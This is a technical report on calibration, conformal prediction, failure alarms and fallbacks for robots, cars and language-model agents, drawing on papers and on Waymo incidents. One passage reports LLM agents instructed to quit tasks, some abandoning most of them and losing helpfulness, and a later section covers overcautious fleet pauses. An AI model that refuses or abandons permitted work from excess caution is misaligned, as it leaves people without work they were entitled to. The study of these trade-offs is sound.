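A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition for a network that predicts Ŷ with confidence P̂ when the true answer is Y:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. With a well-calibrated failure predictor, the agent fails in about 1% of the runs that were given a 1% chance of failure.

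Nobody can check this for every value of p, so testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin. Suppose 900 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 93% of the time, while another 100 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 40% of the time. The ECE is 3.8 percentage points, and the maximum error is 20.

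Developers can reduce these errors by rescaling the scores, using cases that the network did not train on. Temperature scaling divides all the network's outputs by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax. For outputs of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the largest probability from 94% to 74%. The network still chooses the same answer because the order of the options doesn't change. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct different parts of the score range by different amounts.

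Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were usually overconfident, and that larger ones tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. For a 110-layer network that sorted photos into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set.

### How a good average hides a bad tail

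The ECE gives little weight to bins that contain few cases. One of Guo and colleagues' networks, which read house numbers, had an ECE of only 0.44% before rescaling but a maximum error of 19.4%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.17% but the maximum error only to 18.1%. Part of that maximum may be noise, since a bin with few predictions gives an unreliable estimate. Developers who want to predict rare failures always have this difficulty of estimating from few cases.

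An average can also hide errors within a bin. Suppose a failure predictor predicts a 0.1% chance of failure for each of a million runs. This is correct for 999,000 of them, but in the other 1,000 the true chance is 50%. The agent fails about 1,500 times instead of the predicted 1,000. The calibration error is only 0.05 percentage points, yet a third of all failures occur in the 1,000 misjudged runs.

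The usual bins are also too wide for rare failures. With 15 bins of equal width, as in Guo and colleagues' tests, the lowest bin covers probabilities from 0 to 6.7%, so a run with a one-in-a-million chance of failure shares a bin with a run that has a one-in-twenty chance. Bins that each cover a factor of ten in probability would separate them, but each bin would still need enough failures to estimate its failure rate.

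A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. In the example, a predictor that gave every run a 0.15% chance of failure would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide which runs to stop. Developers therefore also need to measure how well the scores separate failures from successes.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Calibration on held-out cases applies only to similar situations. Suppose that, after temperature scaling, a car's vision network is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. In fog, its accuracy might fall to 60% while its confidence falls only to 85%. A higher temperature would correct this, but the developers would need labelled images taken in fog to find it.

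Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by distorting photos in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. With every method they tried, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photos, but its calibration error rose considerably under stronger distortion. They also ran a test on advertising data, randomly replacing some of the information about each advert and user, and there the rescaled predictions were worse than the original ones.

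Ensembles were generally the most robust. Ovadia and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks, but found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from their size. But even the ensembles' calibration got worse with distortion, and blurred photos of familiar objects are a milder kind of novelty than a flooded street.

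### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score into a guarantee about how often a method will be wrong. It requires no assumptions about the model and only weak ones about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

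1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model was badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new case, keep every possible answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

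The answers kept in step 4 include the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. If all the cases come from the same mix, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n calibration scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even if the model is poor, though step 4 then keeps more answers.

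The same procedure can set an alarm threshold. Developers calculate the novelty scores of a calibration set of 999 ordinary situations and raise an alarm when a later score exceeds the 990th smallest of these scores. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1%. The threshold doesn't limit the miss rate, because the calibration set contains no new situations.

The guarantee is an average over both possible calibration sets and situations. The rate achieved with any particular calibration set will therefore differ somewhat from the target. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 88% to 92%. The rate can also differ between situations. In their example, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method that always includes the correct answer for group A and never does for group B still meets a 90% guarantee.

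The calibration cases and the test case must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from the same mix of situations are exchangeable. If the test case is a kind of situation that the calibration mix lacked, this condition fails and the score can take any value. Suppose the guarantee for ordinary situations is 95% and one situation in 100,000 is new. Even if the method is wrong in every new situation, it will be right at least 94.999% of the time overall. The overall guarantee therefore provides no protection in the new situations.

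Angelopoulos and Bates also cover a version for shifted inputs, which reweights the calibration cases to match the new mix, much as importance sampling reweights test runs. Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of situations that are missing from the calibration set.

### The smallest error that n cases can support

If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then k in step 3 is n + 1, but there are only n scores, so the threshold becomes infinite. The method then keeps every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless, and a novelty alarm with this threshold never goes off.

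The number of calibration cases, n, limits how low the error rate can be when the threshold is one of their scores. A new case has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a threshold set at the highest score has that error rate. An error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration cases.

This is still an average over possible calibration sets. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million cases to be 95% confident that one particular set gives an error rate below one in a million.

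The limit also restricts an obvious remedy for the problem of groups A and B, calibrating each group separately. If the warehouse robot's developers have 20 calibration cases with a forklift in view, they can't support an error rate below 1 in 21 for such cases.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Its system, KnowNo, deals with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

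A language model proposes four actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five lettered options, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo keeps the options whose confidence is above a threshold set by conformal prediction. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. For example, if the threshold were 20% and the model gave 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both would remain and the robot would ask which to use.

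In a task with several steps, the model's confidence at one step depends on what happened earlier, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one case. They score each calibration run by the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct action at any step, so the guarantee applies to the whole run.

Labeling the 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. In one test, a robot arm had to sort three food items according to a person's partly unknown preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It planned correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, asking for help in 58% of steps. Without help, those success rates were 41% and 38%. A simpler method, which adds options until their total confidence passes a fixed level, needed help in 72% of steps to achieve the same planning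 success.

Poor confidence scores lead a robot to ask for help more often instead of making more errors. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two answer letters, on a kitchen task. Its plans still met the 85% target, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model.

The guarantee holds only if the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the chosen action. In the same kitchen task, the main model's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because these conditions were sometimes not met. The person must also always answer correctly, and the scenarios must come from the same mix as the calibration cases.

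KnowNo is good evidence that conformal prediction can control common errors caused by ambiguity, but not that it can control rare ones. The lowest target error rate Ren and colleagues tried was 1%, and only in simulation. They also wanted 99% confidence that the guarantee held for their particular calibration set, and 400 calibration cases can't support an error rate below about 1.1% at that confidence level.

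### Why most alarms are false

When new situations are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is new, and a detector catches 95% of the new ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ten million situations then include 100 new ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also raises 99,999 false alarms, 1% of the other 9,999,900 situations, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct.

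Catching every new situation would raise the share of correct alarms only to one in 1,000. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to about one in 106. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 105,000.

Developers can check such a false-alarm rate because ordinary situations are plentiful. The 95% detection rate is much harder to check. Developers would need to sample about ten million situations at random to find 100 new ones, and somebody would have to recognise those 100 without relying on the detector. If developers invent new situations for the test instead, they will measure only how well the detector catches the kinds they thought of.

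### A threshold based on costs

A low share of correct alarms does not mean that the agent should ignore them. If stopping costs S, a failure costs F, and the agent will fail with probability p if it continues, then continuing costs p · F on average. Assuming that stopping prevents the failure, the agent should stop when

p > S/F

If stopping costs $5 and a failure costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 5 in a million. If stopping prevents only 80% of failures, that threshold rises to 6.25 in a million. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the decision should depend on whether an intervention is worth more than it costs, not on the size of the uncertainty score.

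The detector above is worth using at these costs. Suppose that the agent fails in a tenth of new situations and never in ordinary ones, and that stopping always prevents the failure. The table compares three policies over ten million situations.

| Policy | Stops | Expected failures | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 10 | $10 million |
| Always stop | 10 million | 0 | $50 million |
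| Stop at every alarm | 100,000 | 0.5 | $1 million |

After an alarm, the chance of failure is about 95 in a million, 19 times the threshold for stopping, so stopping is the right decision even though 99.9% of the alarms are false. This depends on the guess that the agent fails in a tenth of new situations. If it failed in fewer than about one in 190, ignoring the alarms would be better. If each stop needs a person's attention, there may also not be enough people for 100,000 stops.

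Few calibration sets are large enough to check a threshold of 5 in a million. Conformal prediction would need at least 199,999 cases for that error rate, 500 times as many as Ren and colleagues used. Measuring the failure rate directly, with a standard error of 10% of the rate, would take about 20 million runs in situations with that predicted risk.

When developers can't check the probabilities, they can reasonably set the threshold several times lower than the formula gives, as long as this doesn't make the agent stop in a large share of ordinary situations. A needless stop wastes at most $5, but if the predictor gives a risk of 4 in a million when the true risk is 400 in a million, continuing costs $400 on average.

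### The confidence of language-model agents

A language model that lacks an answer may guess without showing that it needs help. An agent working on a long task also has to judge whether the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three common measures of uncertainty on two kinds of simulated customer-service task, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The measures were how improbable the agent's words were, the entropy of its word probabilities, and the confidence it stated. They ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure between 47% and 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Oh and colleagues point out that many leading models do not provide word probabilities consistently, and that repeating a long task many times to compare the outcomes costs too much.

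*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) got better results by using the whole run. They calculated 48 features from the word probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within a step, and fitted a simple linear model to predict success. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, on factual questions (SimpleQA), difficult science questions (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (HLE).

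| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the agent | 12.1 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| Word probabilities in the last step | 10.1 | 42.4 | 68.6 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 7.1 | 13.9 | 43.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method, with fewer features | 6.8 | 10.2 | 3.1 |

Temperature scaling probably failed on HLE because the agents failed at most of these questions, and it can pull a yes-or-no confidence towards 50% but not below it. The improvement on HLE is also of limited use for an alarm. The chance of ranking a success above a failure rose only from 61% to 64%, so the method mainly learned that success was unlikely in general. The improvement on GPQA is more useful, because this chance rose from 59% to 71%. All these figures are approximate, because another language model judged which answers were correct and disagreed with human experts in 5% to 10% of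 the cases they checked.

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of completing the task, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, so the product is 25%. If both steps depend on the same coin toss and succeed on heads, the true chance is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero.

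Lin and colleagues also measured how calibration changes during a run by having agents state at every step how likely they were to complete the task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points too pessimistic over the first ten steps and 42 points too optimistic over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B was too optimistic throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points late. Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs that last beyond 40 steps end in failure, but the agents did not lower their confidence enough.

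The number of steps in a run predicted its outcome better than the agent's stated confidence did. Step count ranked successes above failures 76% of the time for Qwen and 77% for Llama, compared with 53% and 29% for stated confidence. Llama therefore tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Isotonic regression reduced Llama's calibration error to almost zero, but only by making its confidence nearly the same in every run.

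A lower average error after rescaling can also hide errors in late steps. Lin and colleagues used all steps together to rescale the confidence of another model, Qwen2.5-32B, on questions that require facts from several articles. The average error fell from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but the overconfidence in late steps hardly changed. Developers therefore need to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

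Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model than Qwen2.5-32B, answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with 66%, but its calibration error was twice as large and it was overconfident at every step. Its confidence still predicted success better than the step count did, because most runs were short and the step count was therefore uninformative. Newer models may behave differently, so developers need to compare confidence and step count on their own tasks.

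In ALFWorld, an alarm triggered by low confidence would often have missed the time when stopping could still have helped. The first mistake came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both were about 85% confident in the mistaken action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded because the agents had used up too many steps recovering.

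## Deciding what the agent does after an alarm

When the warehouse robot's detector goes off, the robot needs a fallback, and each possible fallback is safe in some situations and harmful in others.

| Fallback | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing will hit the agent or need the space it occupies | The agent blocks traffic or an emergency route |
| Slow down | The danger falls with speed, and the agent can still stop later | The danger is much the same at any speed, as with deep water |
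| Switch to a simpler policy | The simpler policy does not depend on whatever has failed | Both policies rely on the same faulty sensor |
| Ask a person | Waiting is safe, and the person can see what matters | Many agents ask at once, or the answer is wrong |
| Give up the task | The agent has not begun a step that it must finish | The work is left half done, for example with files deleted but not yet copied |
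| Stay out of such conditions | Someone can predict the conditions, and others can do the work | Conditions change faster than the forecast, or the alternative is riskier |

The cost of stopping depends on where the agent is. In the earlier example, a stop cost $5 and a failure cost $1 million, so the threshold for stopping was a 5-in-a-million chance of failure. If the agent is a car in a live traffic lane, and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 crash, a stop costs $15 on average and the threshold triples to 15 in a million.

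When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry standard to set minimum requirements for this state. He says a car should arguably get a lower automation rating if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

An agent that asks a person for help nearly always needs another fallback until the answer arrives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay between a car and its remote assistants of about 150 milliseconds within the US and 250 from abroad. At 40 mph, a car travels about 3 metres in 150 milliseconds, but over 500 metres if the person takes 30 seconds to answer. In letters to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro wrote that its cars automatically come to a safe state if they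 lose the connection completely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the same office, objects that such plans assume the car can get off the road without guidance.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every option to see what works, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be irreparable. Plaut gives the example of an agent choosing between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without more information, the agent cannot tell which is which until it has made an irreversible choice.

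Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give the agent a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. Let μ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this probability. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of μ over all the steps, and its regret is

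R = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action)

The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The agent would then be nearly as safe as the mentor while needing help less and less often.

The agent can learn from a mentor's answer only if it can apply that answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. They call this local generalization.

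They prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, the worst-case regret of any algorithm that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing share of steps approaches 1, the highest possible value.

A numerical version of their construction shows why. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average. The safe action varies unpredictably between sections, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes about 450,000 slightly risky actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

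The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. (For some of these classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on a few points.) The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight. At random steps it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of the candidates that disagreed with the answer.
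2. At the other steps, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and checks what that candidate would do.
3. If the mentor has already chosen that action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each mistake can be. This supports acting normally in familiar situations and asking in new ones.

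The guarantee improves very slowly when inputs have many features. With n features over T steps, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times as many steps with one feature and 10⁴² times as many with ten. An actual agent may ask far fewer questions than the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

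The agent also needs a good mentor, because the theorem only guarantees that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest not using an agent in high-stakes work unless a mentor is available who is almost always safe. In their model, the mentor answers each question in the same step the agent asks it, however many questions there are. The agent must also measure the similarity of inputs perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

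Later work relaxes some of these conditions. Plaut describes an extension to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they meet later. Plaut and Liaw study an agent that has no mentor. It can either follow its trained policy or abstain by using a safe fallback that earns no reward. The agent tries its policy only in situations close enough to its training to explore safely, and stops using it in those where it does badly. It always abstains in situations further from its training, even though the policy might work well in some of them. Its performance approaches the best possible, provided that rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar and that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The method needs a fallback that is always safe, which a car in a live traffic lane does not have.

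### Language-model agents that may quit

Software agents often have a safe fallback, which is to leave the task alone. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models will use it. They gave 12 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. For example, a user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a certain note, but the note contained two addresses.

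Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention quitting, and a simple version told the model that it could quit at any time. A specific version told it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely, but not to quit if it could first gather information safely.

A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The specific instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.17 for the simple ones, and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin task, an agent with the simple instructions identified the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address.

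| Model | Safety, baseline → specific | Helpfulness, baseline → specific | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by an average of 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, or 8% of its baseline, while GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 27%.

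Claude Sonnet 4's safety score is also lower than expected from its quit rate. A run with no risky action scores 3, so if the model had quit 72% of tasks before doing anything risky, its average would have been 2.17 even if it had scored 0 on the rest. The actual average was 2.22. Either many of the quits came after a risky step, or the model did very badly on the tasks it continued. An instruction to quit may therefore need a check that the agent quits before it takes a risky step.

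This is good evidence that a few sentences of instruction can make some agents much more cautious. But every task contained a trap, and the simulator was set to make failure more likely, so the experiment does not show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Plaut also points out that the experiment did not test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, which might have worked just as well.

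### A car that slowed down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

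The car detected the water but responded in the wrong way for the danger. Slowing down helps with a pedestrian who might step into the road, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, but deep water is still dangerous to a slow car. The recall report says the defect occurs on faster roads, where cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. The report gives no cause. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so a designer might reasonably prefer slowing down for most obstacles there.

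Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This does not require a better driving policy, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. In May, another car was stranded in Atlanta after a heavy downpour, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxi after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo later updated the software to detect floodwater better and made its weather alerts respond faster.

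### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB reports that the car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

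The car had already stopped safely when it asked for help, and the answer led it to commit a violation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes remote assistance as advice that the car can reject, but a car that asks because it is unsure has little basis for rejecting the answer. This car followed the advice, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey takes this as a reason to doubt similar assurances from all seven companies it questioned.

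It could still take its own estimate into account. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and assistants give the wrong answer 1% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

That is far too high for driving past children. A second "No" from another assistant would lower it to about 0.1% if the two assistants' mistakes were independent, but they might not be, since both would see the same video. When waiting takes a minute and a wrong answer could kill someone, the car can require more evidence for driving on than for staying put.

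### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

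Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

During those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

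San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and it acknowledged that they needed to change to suit its current scale. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman notes that an earthquake would have been a more serious test.

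### How many helpers a fleet needs

Such a backlog can form quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car asks for help once every two hours and requests take 30 seconds on average, there are 500 requests an hour, or 250 minutes of work. That keeps about four helpers busy on average, but more are needed because requests do not arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, 62% of them have to wait with five helpers, but only about 1% with ten.

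Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help once every ten minutes. The fleet then makes 100 requests a minute, enough to keep 50 helpers busy, so the company needs somewhat more than 50 to prevent long queues. With only ten, it can answer 20 requests a minute, and about half the fleet is stopped within ten minutes.

The queue grows until so few cars are still driving that they make no more than 20 requests a minute. By then, 200 cars are driving and 800 are stopped, and each request takes about 40 minutes to answer, even though the cars drive no worse than before.

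Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If all 70 could answer 30-second requests without a break, they could help each car about once every 21 minutes. Outsiders can't tell how much spare capacity this leaves, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help. Waymo says only that a request typically takes seconds.

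### Alarms that come all at once

A small team can serve a large fleet only because the cars normally need help at different times. In the invented fleet, cars normally make about 83 requests in ten minutes, and random variation would rarely push this above 110. A blackout, flood or faulty software update causes hundreds because it affects many cars at once. Measuring how often single cars raise alarms on ordinary days will not reveal this risk.

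Adding staff is the simplest remedy, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on ordinary days. Another is to answer a question once for all the cars it applies to. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, and its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars at dark traffic lights there then need not contact remote assistance. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

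Sending one answer to the whole fleet also spreads any mistake in it. If assistants answer requests from 1,000 cars separately, with a 1% error rate, about ten cars get wrong answers, but one wrong instruction to the fleet affects all 1,000. Dropping the confirmations also removes a safety check. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings caused a crash, the crash rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,300 by the rule of three, and assistants had confirmed some of those crossings.

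When requests still exceed capacity, the order in which helpers answer them matters. Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may have to free particular cars first. In a first-come, first-served queue, a car that is blocking a fire engine would wait behind dozens of cars that are in nobody's way. Cars facing a long wait should also leave the intersection while they still can.

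### The cost of too much caution

Developers who respond to one accident by making an agent more cautious can cause a different kind of failure. On 18 November 2026, seven months after the flood in San Antonio, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco during a storm. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of its cars had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams. A traffic jam is much less serious than a car ending up in a creek, but it can delay an ambulance.

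Staying out has drawbacks that are harder to see. Waymo's San Antonio service opened in late February 2026 and did not take passengers again until September, about five months after the flood. A few dozen cars at the fleet's average mileage would have driven roughly a million miles in that time. Pausing the whole fleet for that long would remove nearly 90 million miles, at the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February.

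Whether such a pause makes people safer depends on how they travel instead. Waymo told Markey's office that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If that holds and passengers switch to human-driven cars, a long pause across the fleet would probably cause more injuries than it prevents, unless the fault that prompted it is common or very dangerous. A pause limited to flood-prone roads during heavy rain avoids most of this harm, because the cars can keep driving everywhere else.

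## Combining search, repair and detection

Search, repair and detection each remove part of the failure rate, so the rate that remains is a product:

p = p₀ · s · t · (1 − d · h)

Here p₀ is the original failure rate, s is the share of failures left after the developers repair the cases their search found, and t is the share of those that remain because the repairs did not transfer to them. The detector catches a share d of the remaining failures in time, and the fallback prevents a share h of those.

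Suppose the warehouse robot fails once in 10,000 runs. If direct repair leaves 20% of the failures and transfer halves the rest, the rate falls to 10 in a million runs. If a detector then catches 90% of the remaining failures and a fallback prevents 95% of those caught, together they prevent 85.5%, and the final rate is about 1.5 in a million. But the failures that remain after repair may also be the hardest to detect. If the detector catches only 30% of them, the final rate is about 7 in a million, nearly five times as high.

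### Why the factors depend on one another

The formula is exact only if the developers measure each share on the failures that remain after the earlier steps. Measuring the detector once, on an older version of the agent, and reusing the result takes much less work.

An invented example shows the error this can cause. Out of 100 failures in a million runs, 90 involve something conspicuous. The detector catches all 90 and none of the other 10. Repairs then remove 87 of the conspicuous failures and 3 of the others. The unchanged detector now catches 3 of the 10 remaining failures, where before it caught 90 of 100. The robot alone fails a tenth as often as before, but with the detector and fallback its failure rate has only halved, from 14.5 to about 7 in a million.

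The policy and the detector are likely to fail on the same inputs when they share data and features. If the features do not distinguish a road worker's portable stop sign from a fixed one, the policy will choose the wrong action and the detector will not flag the situation. If a kind of failure is missing from the test set, neither the repairs nor the tuning of the detector will account for it.

The problem can occur even when the safety monitor and the driving network use different sensors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. They paired it with a hand-written safety monitor that detected obstacles and braked using lidar, which the network did not use. They ran each version in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the crashes to see which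 ones the monitor would have prevented. The table compares the second and fifth versions, the two that drove most safely.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
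| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed more often than the second in all four conditions, even though it was the better driver on its own. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less often than the second version without the monitor and 18% more often with it. A tester who estimated accidents from the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's results on the second version would have underestimated them by 39%. These cars crashed every few kilometres, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not that it is common in mature systems.

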